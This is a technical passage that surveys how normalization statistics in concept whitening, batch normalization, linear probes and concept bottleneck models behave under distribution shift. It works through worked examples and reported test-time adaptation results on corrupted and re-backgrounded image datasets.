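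The size of the error depends on which whitening matrix the layer uses. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) compares five. Concept whitening uses ZCA, the only symmetric one, which keeps the whitened activations as close as possible to the originals. ZCA-cor standardizes each activation before whitening. Rescaling a channel doesn't change the correlations, so with ZCA-cor R = I and re-estimation would undo the doubling exactly. PCA whitening would be a poor choice because it orders its axes by variance, and *Decorrelated Batch Normalization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) shows that a small change in the data can then swap two axes. If the axes for "airplane" and "bed" were swapped, each would have the other's label.

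Concept whitening has no separate step to estimate the missing rotation, but some methods for other kinds of data do. *SPDAlign* (2026), which adapts classifiers of brain recordings to new people and sessions, aligns the means and then corrects a rotation, using no labels from the new data.

### When only the prevalence changes

Re-estimation can also do harm when the concept looks exactly as it did before. Suppose raw scores on one axis average 5 for images with the concept and 0 for images without it, with normal noise of standard deviation 1. If a share p of the images contains the concept, the raw scores have mean 5p and variance 25p(1 − p) + 1.

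| | Concept in 10% of images | Concept in 60% of images, re-estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of raw scores | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation of raw scores | 1.80 | 2.65 |
| Normalized score of a typical positive | 2.50 | 0.76 |
| Share of positives above a threshold of 1.5 | 96% | 2% |

The alarm now misses nearly every positive, even though no image has changed. With frozen statistics, a typical positive would still score 2.50 and the alarm would catch 96% of positives. In the extreme case where every image contains the concept, re-estimation subtracts the concept's average, so a typical positive scores zero. Vianna and colleagues saw the same pattern in an image classifier with re-estimated batch normalization, where accuracy on a class was very poor when that class filled the test batch. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) also links the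 harm from re-estimation to the mismatch in class proportions, and *SPDIM* (Kobler, 2024) reports that statistical alignment of brain recordings hurts generalization when label proportions change.

Jhawar and Wang (2026), in *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, reduce the choice to a single threshold. Two classes have normally distributed scores centred at −2 and 2, with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold starts at 0. An operator can leave it there or move it to the mean of the new data. If that mean is 1, two explanations are possible, and their formulas give these error rates for a very large sample:

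| Why the mean rose to 1 | Threshold kept at 0 | Threshold moved to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every score rose by 1 | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Positives went from 50% to 75% of the data | 2.3% | 11.9% |

In the second case, the best threshold is about −0.27 because positives have become more likely, so raising it to 1 moves it the wrong way. No rule that uses only the mean can make the right choice in both cases, however much unlabelled data it has. More detailed statistics can help. In this example, the variance stays at 5 if all the scores rise by the same amount, but falls to 4 if the proportions change. The variance would be less reliable for telling the cases apart if the shift could also stretch or compress the scores.

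Even when every score has moved, re-estimating the threshold helps only if there is enough data. Jhawar and Wang prove that for each sample size n there is one critical shift, above which the re-estimated threshold makes fewer errors than the frozen one and below which it makes more. For large n, the critical shift is close to √(μ² + σ²)/√n, the standard error of the sample mean, where ±μ are the class centres and σ is the standard deviation within each class. With the numbers above, it is about 0.45 for 25 images and 0.22 for 100.

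A compromise is to blend the old and new statistics. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, use the mean

μ̄ = (Nμ + nμ′)/(N + n)

and blend the variances in the same way. Here n is the number of test images and N says how many images the training statistics should count for. A large N amounts to frozen statistics, and N = 0 to full re-estimation. The blend reduces the noise from a small sample, but it doesn't solve the prevalence problem. With equal weights in the example above, the alarm would catch 44% of positives, compared with 96% for frozen statistics.

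### Why a ranking can survive when a threshold fails

In the prevalence example, re-estimation does not change AUROC. Every raw score r becomes (r − 3)/2.65 instead of (r − 0.5)/1.80, and both formulas preserve the order of the images. More generally, if every score s on an axis becomes as + b, with a > 0, then s₁ > s₂ implies as₁ + b > as₂ + b. AUROC therefore stays the same, as it did when a new camera halved every airplane score. *proxymate* (2026) proves that AUROC is unchanged under any strictly increasing transformation, and concludes that no such transformation can repair a ranking that has already been lost.

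A threshold t has no such protection, because an alarm at t on the new scores is equivalent to one at (t − b)/a on the old scores. In the first example, b was 1.5, so a threshold of 2 behaved like one of 0.5.

The ranking is safe only if a and b are the same for every image. A haze that adds 1.5 to the scores of negatives but doesn't change those of positives would damage it. Re-estimating the statistics separately for each batch can by itself make a and b differ between images. Suppose some batches contain the concept in 10% of their images and others in 60%, as in the table above. The ranking is nearly perfect within each batch, but a positive from a 60% batch outscores a negative from a 10% batch only about 94% of the time, compared with 99.98% for the raw scores.

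The damage can be much greater. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct a score that ranks perfectly within every group but differs so much between groups that group membership dominates the pooled ranking. With ten groups of equal size, each half positive, AUROC is 1 in every group but 0.55 in the pooled data. This drop doesn't matter if a reviewer only compares images from the same batch.

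A turned reading direction is more serious because it can harm the ranking as well as the threshold, and a new threshold cannot repair the ranking. Suppose that images with the concept lie 2 units from images without it, on average, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. An axis that points along this difference has an AUROC of 0.92. If the axis turns by θ, the gap between the two groups shrinks to 2 cos θ while the noise stays the same. At 37 degrees, the gap is 1.6 and AUROC falls to 0.87. A threshold set 1 unit above the average negative then catches 73% of positives, down from 84%, with no fewer false alarms. At 90 degrees, AUROC is 0.5, and beyond that the axis tends to rank images without the concept higher.

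### Probes follow the same formulas

Researchers often standardize activations before they fit a linear probe. If D is the diagonal matrix of the training standard deviations, the probe's score is

t(z) = wᵀD⁻¹(z − μ) + b

where w and b are the learned weights and offset. This is a concept score with D⁻¹ in place of W and w in place of qⱼ, plus a constant. Under a shift with frozen statistics, the scores have mean wᵀD⁻¹(μ′ − μ) + b and variance wᵀD⁻¹Σ′D⁻¹w. With re-estimated statistics, the reading direction goes from D⁻¹w to D′⁻¹w. For example, if w = (1, 1) and the training standard deviations are 1 and 4, the probe reads along (1, 0.25). If the second standard deviation falls to 1 and the operator re-estimates it, the probe reads along (1, 1), a turn of 31 degrees.

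Unlike whitening, standardization ignores correlations, so re-estimation can miss a shift altogether. In the earlier example of the flipped correlation, with w = (1, 1) and b = 0, the variance of the probe's scores falls from 3.2 to 0.8, which halves their standard deviation. A threshold that was two standard deviations above the mean is now four above it, and the share of inputs that trigger it falls from 2.3% to about 0.003%. Re-estimating each coordinate's mean and standard deviation changes nothing, because the shift leaves them the same.

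Leaving out the standardization doesn't avoid the problem. A probe on raw activations computes wᵀz + b, so its average score still shifts by wᵀ(μ′ − μ) when the mean activation changes from μ to μ′.

### How much data a covariance needs

Re-estimating a whitened layer takes far more data than re-estimating batch normalization. For 512 channels, a covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and all of them affect W′. With fewer samples than dimensions, the estimated matrix is rank-deficient, as *The Masked Sample Covariance Estimator* (2011) points out. It shows zero variance in some directions, even if the activations vary there. The matrix therefore can't be inverted, and no exact whitening matrix exists.

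*Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (Vershynin, 2010) shows that a number of samples proportional to d is enough to estimate a d × d covariance matrix to a fixed accuracy if extreme values are rare. For more general distributions, about d log d samples are needed. A smaller sample is enough if most of the variance lies in a few directions, but this is less useful for whitening because the guarantee limits the error relative to the largest variance, while whitening divides by the small ones too. If the largest variance is 100 and the error is 1% of that, a direction with a true variance of 0.5 could have an estimated variance anywhere from 0 to 1.5.

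With d channels and n independent, normally distributed samples, the estimated variance in the worst directions is roughly (1 ± √(d/n))² times the true variance. If a layer has 512 channels and a 7 × 7 map of positions for each photograph, a batch of 64 photographs supplies 3,136 positions. Even if all of them were independent and the distribution had not shifted, the estimates would range from about 0.36 to 1.97 times the true variance. The real error would probably be larger, because neighbouring positions in a photograph resemble each other. Estimating the variance in every direction to within 10% would take about 215,000 independent samples, whereas 800 would usually be enough for a single channel.

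Huang, Zhao and colleagues simulated the effect on individual inputs by whitening the same example with many different random batches and measuring how much its output varied. With batches of 1,024, the variation grew with the number of dimensions for every whitening method and was smallest for batch normalization. They also found that averaging covariances during training and computing W once at the end is more stable than averaging the whitening matrices. Chen and colleagues average the whitening matrices, so even a frozen W can carry some of this noise.

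One remedy is to whiten small groups of channels separately, as Huang, Yang and colleagues do when a batch is too small to estimate the full covariance. With groups of 16, each covariance matrix has only 136 distinct entries. But channels in different groups can stay correlated, so concept axes built from them would lose part of the separation that whitening is meant to provide.

### What the formulas leave out

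The derivation takes the new mean and covariance of the activations as given. In a real network, many nonlinear layers lie between the image and those activations, and a shift in the image rarely amounts to the same matrix A and offset b for every input. For example, fog may completely hide a distant airplane but barely affect one at the gate.

The layers below may also stop encoding the concept. Suppose a blur is so strong that images with and without airplanes produce the same distribution of activations. Re-estimated scores would still have zero mean, unit variance and no correlation, but AUROC would be 0.5 on every axis. Where re-estimation improved accuracy on corrupted images in their experiments, Schneider and colleagues infer that the features the network relies on are still present. On two collections of unusual photographs, re-estimation helped little or not at all, and they suspect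 that the features themselves are the problem there.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives some evidence that concepts can fail in this way. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a small number of active features, which researchers can label with concepts. According to a language model judge, the active concepts matched out-of-distribution images less often than familiar ones. The gap was larger in later layers, where concept whitening's axes were purest on familiar data.

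The formulas also describe the score at one position in the image, whereas Chen and colleagues take the largest score in each small region before averaging. The largest of several numbers depends on their spread as well as their mean. If a region has four independent, normally distributed scores with mean zero and variance 1, their maximum averages 1.03. When the variance is 2.125, as it is under the flipped correlation, the maximum averages 1.50. An image's overall score can therefore rise even when the mean score at each position stays at zero.

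## Experiments that change only the normalization statistics

The algebra above doesn't cover a real network, where a shift passes through many normalization layers with nonlinear layers between them. Researchers can measure the combined effect by running the same weights on the same images twice, once with frozen statistics and once with re-estimated ones, so any difference in the predictions must come from the statistics. Nearly all of these experiments use batch normalization. Concept whitening also relies on stored statistics, so it should face the same problem, and re-estimating them may help there too.

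### Statistics that identify the dataset

Several years before concept whitening, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) proposed in *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* that a network's weights hold its knowledge of the labels, while its normalization statistics hold what is specific to a domain. They took photographs of the same 256 categories from two collections, one made up of Bing search results, and computed a layer's means and variances for batches of 64 photographs. A linear classifier given only those numbers could tell almost perfectly which collection a batch came from.

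The AdaBN method recomputes every channel's mean and variance from unlabelled images of the new domain. The test used 4,652 pictures of 31 kinds of object from Amazon, a digital camera and a webcam. Averaged over the six ways of training on one source and testing on another, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 76.7%. The largest gain, from 70.3% to 74.2%, was for training on Amazon pictures and testing on webcam pictures. In three of the six pairs, accuracy fell by up to half a point. The statistics differed between domains, but correcting them recovered only a little accuracy.

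### Large gains on corrupted photographs

Noise and blur respond much better. Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions at five strengths to its 50,000 validation images. The standard measure is mean corruption error (mCE):

mCE = average over corruptions c of (Σₛ E(c, s) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(c, s))

E(c, s) is the model's error rate under corruption c at strength s, and the denominator is the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. If a model misclassifies 40% of foggy images on average and AlexNet misclassifies 80%, the model scores 50% for fog. An mCE of 100% means that the model makes as many errors as AlexNet, not that every answer is wrong.

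Schneider and colleagues re-estimated the statistics of 25 pre-trained networks from a standard software library. The mCE fell in every family of architectures, typically by about 10 points. For ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, it fell from 76.7% to 62.2%, and accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. Networks already trained to withstand corruption also improved. The mCE of the best such ResNet-50 fell from 53.6% to 45.4%.

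The method needs few images. Without the training statistics, about eight images were enough to match the frozen network, and 32 gave most of the improvement. When Schneider and colleagues used the blended mean and variance described earlier, even one corrupted image lowered ResNet-50's mCE to 71.4%. This is possible because each image contributes many positions to a channel's statistics. The first layer of ResNet-50 has 12,544 positions per image, although the last has only 49.

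Nado and colleagues found that corruption moved many activations outside the range they had covered in training, so later layers received unfamiliar inputs. Re-estimating the normalization statistics brought the activations largely back into range. With batches of 100 images, it gave a ResNet-50 an mCE of 60.28%. Performance dropped only slightly when they stored the statistics of the first batch from each corrupted test set and reused them for all later batches. An operator could therefore re-estimate the statistics once after installing a new camera and then freeze them, so that an image's score no longer depends on which other images are in its batch.

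Two other experiments from 2020 gave similar results. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), re-estimating the statistics from 32 random images of each corruption raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) separated the effect of the statistics from that of further training. Its method re-estimates the statistics, then adjusts each channel's scale γ and offset β to make the network's predictions more confident. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest corruption strength, the error rate was 40.8% with frozen statistics, 17.3% with re-estimated ones and 14.3% with the full method, so re-estimating the statistics accounted for 23.5 points of the 26.5-point reduction.

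*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) confirmed this result by testing one network on all 75 combinations of corruption and strength in CIFAR-10-C. Re-estimating only the normalization statistics raised accuracy by an average of 12.17 points. The gain was 25.94 points for noise and 14.40 for blur, but only 4.55 for weather effects such as fog and snow. In the hardest case, severe impulse noise, accuracy rose from 27.08% to 63.73%. Re-estimation lowered accuracy in seven conditions, all of them mild changes of brightness, fog, contrast or focus. The network was already at least 90% accurate in those conditions, and the losses were small, such as 0.79 points for the mildest change of brightness.

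In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), a network that keeps learning from its own predictions also did better overall with updated statistics than with frozen ones. That network's weights change too, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of the statistics alone.

Batch normalization does not cause the sensitivity to corruption. Schneider and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with group normalization, which computes statistics separately for each image, and got an mCE of 72.4%. With no normalization layers at all, the mCE was 72.0%. Both are better than the 76.7% with frozen batch normalization but much worse than the 62.2% after re-estimation. They infer that corruption shifts the activations in all these networks. In a batch-normalized network, part of the shift shows up in the stored statistics, where it is easy to correct, whereas in the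 others the weights absorb it. A transformer with LayerNorm also lacks this simple correction.

An operator could also use the normalization statistics to notice a shift without labels. Schneider and colleagues measured the distance between the training statistics and those of each corrupted dataset, and found that it tracked the error rate. A line fitted to one corruption predicted accuracy on that corruption to within about 1 to 2 points, but a line fitted to a different corruption of the same category was off by 5 to 15 points. The distance would therefore give only a rough estimate of how much accuracy was lost.

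### Natural shifts and large training sets

Re-estimating the statistics helps much less when photographs differ in content, viewpoint or style. All the error rates below are for ResNet-50. The ImageNet-V2 row comes from Nado and colleagues, and the other rows come from Schneider and colleagues.

| Test images | Error, frozen statistics | Error, re-estimated statistics |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time | 60.8% | 49.3% |
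| ImageNet-C, corruptions shuffled together | 61.1% | 60.9% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) | 63.8% | 59.9% |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual positions and settings) | 78.2% | 76.0% |
| ImageNet-V2 (a new collection made like the original) | 38.0% | 41.7% |

On ImageNet-V2 the training statistics still fit, so re-estimation replaces good values with noisier ones. Schneider and colleagues found that the loss in accuracy disappears as batches grow, which suggests that the 3.7 points in the table are mostly sampling error. They also tested re-estimation on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong, and the error stayed above 99%. Nado and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-A with another network, DenseNet-121, and accuracy rose from 1.80% to 1.87%.

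Changing the normalization statistics can improve calibration even when it does not improve accuracy. Nado and colleagues measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On ImageNet-V2, calibration error fell from 0.085 to 0.065 even though accuracy dropped. On ImageNet-A, it fell from 0.407 to 0.290 as the network's confidence dropped and its accuracy stayed about the same.

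Re-estimating the statistics can also fail to reduce error after a change of domain. Wang and colleagues trained a network on house numbers photographed from the street and tested it on three sets of handwritten digits. On the plain digits of MNIST, re-estimation lowered the error from 18.2% to 15.7%. On MNIST-M, the error was 39.7% with both the original and the re-estimated statistics. Adjusting γ and β as well lowered it to 37.0%, so some of the error could be corrected, but not by changing the means and variances alone.

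The benefit may also shrink as training sets grow. Schneider and colleagues report that re-estimation lowered mCE from 66.6% to 56.7% for a large network trained on ImageNet alone. When the same architecture was first pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, mCE was 51.7% before re-estimation and 51.6% after. For a larger version, mCE worsened slightly, from 45.7% to 47.3%. Nado and colleagues also found that re-estimation harmed a network pre-trained on 300 million images. They suggest that such a large collection already contains many images resembling the corrupted ones, so its statistics are a better guide than those of one small test batch. If so, re-estimation would help an image model with broad pre-training less than the 10-point gains reported in 2020 imply.

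### Batches that misrepresent the data

Re-estimation assumes that a test batch resembles the whole stream of inputs, which may not be true of a small batch. In the experiment by Guha Majumdar and Saha, accuracy with frozen statistics averaged 68.51% across six corruptions at two strengths. Re-estimation raised this to 82.27% with 32 images per batch, 83.35% with 128 and 83.62% with 512. Those batches are all fairly large, and *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, calls it unrealistic to rely on batch size at test time.

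In *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation*, Su, Guo and colleagues (2023) argue that small batches fail mainly because they contain too few classes. With ten equally common classes, they calculate that a training batch of 128 images contains 9.34 classes on average, and a test batch of two contains 1.82. Their formula treats every possible set of class counts as equally likely. If each image is drawn independently, the average is 10(1 − 0.9ⁿ), which gives almost exactly 10 classes for 128 images and 1.9 for two. The argument holds with either formula, because two images give a poor estimate of the average over ten classes. They also found that both the statistics and the accuracy improved when small batches contained more classes.

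Images from a camera or sensor create the same problem even in large batches, because neighbouring frames usually show the same things. Gong, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *NOTE*, tested this with batches of 64 images at the highest strength of corruption. They presented the images either in random order or in an order that kept images of the same class together. The weights were the same throughout, and only the statistics changed:

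| Test set | Error, frozen | Error, re-estimated, random order | Error, re-estimated, classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 42.3% | 21.6% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 66.6% | 46.6% | 65.0% |
| ImageNet-C | 86.1% | 76.0% | 96.9% |

On CIFAR-10-C, re-estimation halved the error when the images came in one order and nearly doubled it when the same images came in the other. Gong and colleagues' explanation is that normalization subtracts whatever features most of the batch shares. This amounts to the prevalence effect from the algebra, but in every layer.

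Re-estimating the statistics also increased error on real recordings. When a network was adapted to rainy driving scenes, where consecutive frames tend to show the same kinds of object, its error was 12.3% with frozen statistics and 35.4% with re-estimated ones. On two sets of recordings from body-worn sensors and phones, re-estimation raised the error from 62.6% to 68.6% and from 50.2% to 56.0%. For a fixed camera at an airport gate, where most frames contain an airplane, frozen statistics would probably be safer unless the image quality had changed badly.

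A batch that mixes several corruptions causes a different error. Suppose fog lowers a channel by 2 and noise raises it by 2. A batch with equal numbers of foggy and noisy images has the same mean as before, so subtracting it corrects neither group. The variance rises by 4, and dividing by the larger standard deviation also weakens the channel's signal. In the table of ResNet-50 results, shuffling the corruptions together reduced the benefit of re-estimation from 11.5 points to 0.2. Nado and colleagues found that calibration still improved when they combined up to 19 corruptions.

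Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined all these conditions in *Adapt in the Wild* and concluded that batch normalization is a main obstacle to stable adaptation. They ran the full Tent method on strongly corrupted ImageNet images sorted by class. Tent reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 with batch normalization from 18.0% to 2.1%, and of one with group normalization from 30.6% to 22.0%. It improved a transformer with LayerNorm from 29.9% to 47.3%. Tent also changes γ and β, so the normalization statistics may not explain the whole collapse, but Gong and colleagues' results show that the statistics alone can cause one.

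Several remedies make the estimate less dependent on the current batch. One is a moving average:

μᵢ = m · μ(batch i) + (1 − m) · μᵢ₋₁

With a small m, the mean includes many earlier batches and therefore more classes, but it responds slowly when the camera or weather changes. Su and colleagues choose m according to the batch size. Gong and colleagues found that an existing moving-average method reduced the error on the sorted CIFAR-10-C images from 73.4% to 63.6%, still far above the 42.3% error with frozen statistics. *TTN* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) instead mixes old and new statistics in different proportions for each layer, depending on how sensitive the layer is to a change of domain.

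Gong and colleagues' own method keeps a small memory of past images, balanced by predicted class, and uses it to update the statistics. It also adds a new normalization layer that departs from the stored statistics only when an image differs from them by more than chance would explain. The error on the sorted images fell to 21.1%, about the same as re-estimation achieved on images in random order. However, the network has to be trained with the new layer, and a memory balanced by class would protect a concept axis only if the concept is as common within each class as it was in training. For example, equal numbers of kitchens and bedrooms don't help the "person" axis if the new kitchens are crowded and the kitchens in training were empty.

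### Do full covariances help?

All the results so far concern one mean and one variance per channel. Concept whitening also depends on correlations between channels, which distribution shift can change. Niu and colleagues measure feature redundancy by squaring the correlation between every pair of features, adding up the squares and dividing by the number of features minus one. This measure is 0 for two uncorrelated features and 1.28 for two with a correlation of 0.8. In a ResNet-50 with group normalization, redundancy before any adaptation rose steadily across the five strengths of corruption. A frozen whitening matrix in such a network would therefore leave the axes partly correlated, and the correlation would grow with the strength of the corruption.

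Re-estimating the statistics for each channel only partly corrects this. Nado and colleagues compared a small network's last hidden layer on clean and corrupted images, using the eigenvalues of its covariance matrices, which give the variance along each principal direction. Re-estimation brought the eigenvalues closer to those of the training data, but a clear gap remained.

Li and colleagues compared adapting variances with adapting full covariances by testing AdaBN alongside CORAL, which whitens the features of the training domain and then gives them the covariance of the new domain. CORAL does this only in the network's last layer, whereas AdaBN changes every normalization layer. Average accuracy was 75.5% with neither method, 76.3% with CORAL, 76.7% with AdaBN and 77.2% with both.

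Adding the full covariance to AdaBN raised accuracy by half a point on average. Accuracy rose in three of the six pairs of domains, by as much as 3.1 points from webcam to Amazon pictures, and fell in the other three by up to 0.8. The dataset is too small and the results are too mixed to show that full covariances are better. The comparison also tests a full covariance in one layer against variances in many, so it can't show which statistic works better when both are used in the same layers.

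Li and colleagues did not decorrelate the channels throughout the network, because small batches cause the inversion problem described earlier and inverting a matrix for every layer would take a lot of computation. The success of a per-channel estimate from 32 images is therefore not evidence that a whitening matrix estimated from 32 images would work.

Reducing correlations can still help when it is done by adjusting the trained parameters γ and β at test time. Niu and colleagues add a penalty on redundancy to this adjustment, and report that the penalty improves accuracy even on its own. They compute it from the average features of each predicted class, which avoids estimating a covariance from one small batch. But because the method changes trained parameters, its success doesn't show what replacing only the matrix W would do.

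The same limitation applies to most whitening layers designed for new domains. Some keep a separate covariance for each domain and train on unlabelled images from the new one. Others, designed for driving scenes, add a training penalty only on covariances that change when an image's colours change. Both approaches alter the weights, so a gain in accuracy could come from better features as well as better statistics.

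### From class labels to concept axes

These experiments measure the network's accuracy and how well its confidence matches that accuracy, but none of them tracks a named concept. When accuracy recovers after the normalization statistics are re-estimated, the later layers must again be receiving activations they can use, and we can reasonably infer that many directions have regained roughly their old meaning. The inference is weaker for any single direction, because the predictions may barely depend on it, as with the age axis in Chen and colleagues' skin lesion model.

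Benz and colleagues come closest to testing the activations themselves. They compared a ResNet-50's features for clean images with its features for the same images under noise. Re-estimation raised the cosine similarity between the two at all five noise strengths. This is better evidence about concept axes than accuracy is, because it shows that an image's features moved back towards their clean values. But the comparison covers all the features at once. In a whitened layer with 512 axes that contribute equally, reversing the sign of the airplane axis would lower the cosine similarity only from 1 to 0.996, even though airplanes would then rank last on that axis.

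Benz and colleagues also interpret the statistics as a record of an image's style rather than its content. They found that the statistics of different random batches were similar, while those of clean and noisy batches differed more. If style and content were fully separate, re-estimation could remove a blue cast without changing any airplane score. But random batches of ImageNet photographs all contain a similar mixture of classes, which may be why their statistics are similar. In Gong and colleagues' sorted streams, which lack that mixture, content also enters the statistics, and re-estimation removes it.

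Concept whitening replaces only one of a network's batch normalization layers, which complicates re-estimating its statistics. Nado and colleagues froze the statistics in every layer of a small network except the last normalization layer, and re-estimated those. The network did noticeably worse on corrupted images than with everything frozen. They conclude that one layer can't make up for the errors that accumulate in all the layers before it, although a network trained with only a single normalization layer near its output kept most of the benefit of re-estimation. Re-estimating only the concept whitening layer might therefore damage it. It looks more promising to re-estimate the earlier batch normalization layers, which need little data, and keep μ, W and Q frozen. If the earlier layers remove most of the shift, the activations that reach the concept layer may again fit its stored statistics,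 and its axes would not have to rotate.

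## Concept bottleneck models on shifted test sets

Researchers have tested concept bottleneck models on shifted data far more often than they have tested concept whitening. Most of these tests report only whether the final label is right, though that is better evidence about the concepts in a bottleneck model than in a whitened layer.

### Birds on new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues provided the best-known evidence that bottlenecks make a model more robust. They built a dataset called TravelingBirds by cutting each bird out of its photograph and pasting it onto a new background. In the training set, each of the 200 species had its own type of background. In the test set, they shuffled the backgrounds, so a cuckoo that had always appeared on a forest path now appeared in a coffee shop.

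The bottleneck model f(g(x)) has three versions. In each, g predicts concepts from the input x, and f predicts the species from concepts. The independent version trains f on the true concepts, the sequential version trains f on the concepts that g predicts, and the joint version trains f and g together. The standard model learns only from the species labels.

| Model | Label error, original photographs | Label error, TravelingBirds | Concept error, original photographs | Concept error, TravelingBirds |
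|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The models in the "original photographs" columns were trained as well as tested on the original photographs, so those columns give only a rough idea of how much the shift reduced accuracy. Still, the standard model was the most accurate on the original photographs but the least accurate on TravelingBirds, where it trailed the other models by 13 to 15 points.

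Koh and colleagues attribute this to several species sharing each concept. Black wings, for example, appear in training against the background of every black-winged species, so no single background indicates black wings. Each species appears against only one background, which makes the background an easy shortcut for predicting the species.

The bottleneck makes this shortcut harder to use but doesn't remove it. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same 112 attribute labels, so a background that identifies the species in the training set, such as a forest path, also identifies all 112 attributes. A network could learn to predict "black wings" from a list of backgrounds, though learning to recognise the wings is simpler. The concept error rate of 7.2% suggests that some of this happened, since it means about eight wrong attributes per bird, compared with about four on the original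 photographs. A model that marked every attribute absent would still do far worse, with an error rate of about 20%, because Koh and colleagues' other results imply that roughly a fifth of the attributes are present in a typical bird.

They describe the test as a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, also report that changing the background lowers the accuracy of concept models on bird photographs, to around 66% from 80% on test images that matched the training data.

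### Waterbirds and the missing bird concepts

Choi and colleagues show how much depends on the set of concepts. They add bottlenecks to foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on broad collections of data. Most of their experiments use versions of CLIP, which maps images and captions into the same space. If φ(x) is the list of features that the foundation model computes for an image, the prediction is

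WCφ(x) + b

Each row of C is the direction of one concept, so Cφ(x) is the list of concept scores, and W holds the weight of each concept for each class. Because WC is a single matrix, this bottleneck is a linear classifier on the features φ(x), with each class's weights restricted to linear combinations of the concept directions. If no such combinations separate the classes, the bottleneck will misclassify some examples whatever the choice of W.

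Choi and colleagues contrast the low-level shifts described earlier, such as noise, with concept-level shifts. In a concept-level shift, the distribution of concept scores changes but the distribution of predictions should not. They define a set of concepts as complete if some classifier that uses only those concepts gives the same distribution of predictions before and after both kinds of shift. Taken literally, a classifier that answers "landbird" every time meets this condition. The intended meaning is that one rule from concepts to labels works in both places. They then list three ways a bottleneck can fail:

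- Noise or blur changes the concept scores, although the content of the image is the same.
- The scores change correctly with the content, but the final layer relies on concepts that no longer go with the label.
- The set is incomplete, so no final layer could work in both places.

The table shows average accuracy per class on the training distribution and on the shifted test set. The linear classifier uses the foundation model's features directly. The concept bank's directions come from example images with and without each concept. The learned concepts are unnamed directions chosen to make the predictions accurate.

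| Shifted test set | Linear classifier | Bottleneck, concept bank | Bottleneck, learned concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, mild corruption | 93.3% → 84.1% | 92.6% → 82.6% | 96.3% → 89.8% |
| Waterbirds | 97.4% → 54.1% | 97.8% → 32.0% | 98.8% → 45.0% |
| Metashift | 97.3% → 80.4% | 97.9% → 84.5% | 97.2% → 90.5% |
| Camelyon17 | 92.1% → 93.7% | 89.1% → 89.7% | 97.0% → 95.0% |

In this version of Waterbirds, every landbird in the training set stands on land and every waterbird on water, and the test set swaps the backgrounds. The training labels therefore match the background as well as they match the bird. The concept bank contained natural scenes, colours and textures, but no bird parts, so the bottleneck could use little besides the background. Its 32.0% accuracy is below the 50% expected from guessing because the background now predicts the wrong class. The linear classifier could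 also use features of the bird, and its accuracy fell only to about 50%.

This probably accounts for much of the difference from TravelingBirds, where all 112 concepts describe the bird. The experiments also differ in that Koh and colleagues trained the whole network to predict the concepts, whereas Choi and colleagues kept the foundation model fixed.

In Metashift, the training images mostly show cats with sofas or beds and dogs with benches or bikes, while the test images show both animals with shelves. The misleading cue is absent from the test images rather than reversed, and the concept bottleneck models did better than the linear classifier.

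In Camelyon17, the test images are tissue slides from a hospital not in the training set. Neither the linear classifier nor the concept-bank bottleneck lost accuracy on them. Both used a foundation model trained on many kinds of medical image. When Choi and colleagues replaced it with one trained mainly on chest X-rays, accuracy at the new hospital fell from 79.9% to 68.4% for the linear classifier and from 76.9% to 67.4% for the bottleneck. The stability in the table therefore seems to come mostly from the foundation model's features rather than from the concepts.

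### Adapting a bottleneck without labels

Choi and colleagues' method, CONDA, adjusts a bottleneck to unlabelled test images. It first guesses a label for each image with two other predictors, the linear classifier and a zero-shot classifier, which compares the image with a caption such as "A photo of" followed by the name of the class. The more confident of the two supplies the guess, or pseudo-label. Three steps follow for each batch:

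1. Concept-score alignment adjusts the concept directions C. The operator has stored the mean and covariance of the concept scores for each class in the training data. The step moves each image's scores towards the stored distribution of its pseudo-label and away from those of the other classes, with a penalty for moving C far from its original value.
2. The second step retrains the final layer, W and b, to reproduce the pseudo-labels.
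3. The third step adds a few new concept directions, five in most experiments, with their own weights. It penalises new directions that resemble the existing ones.

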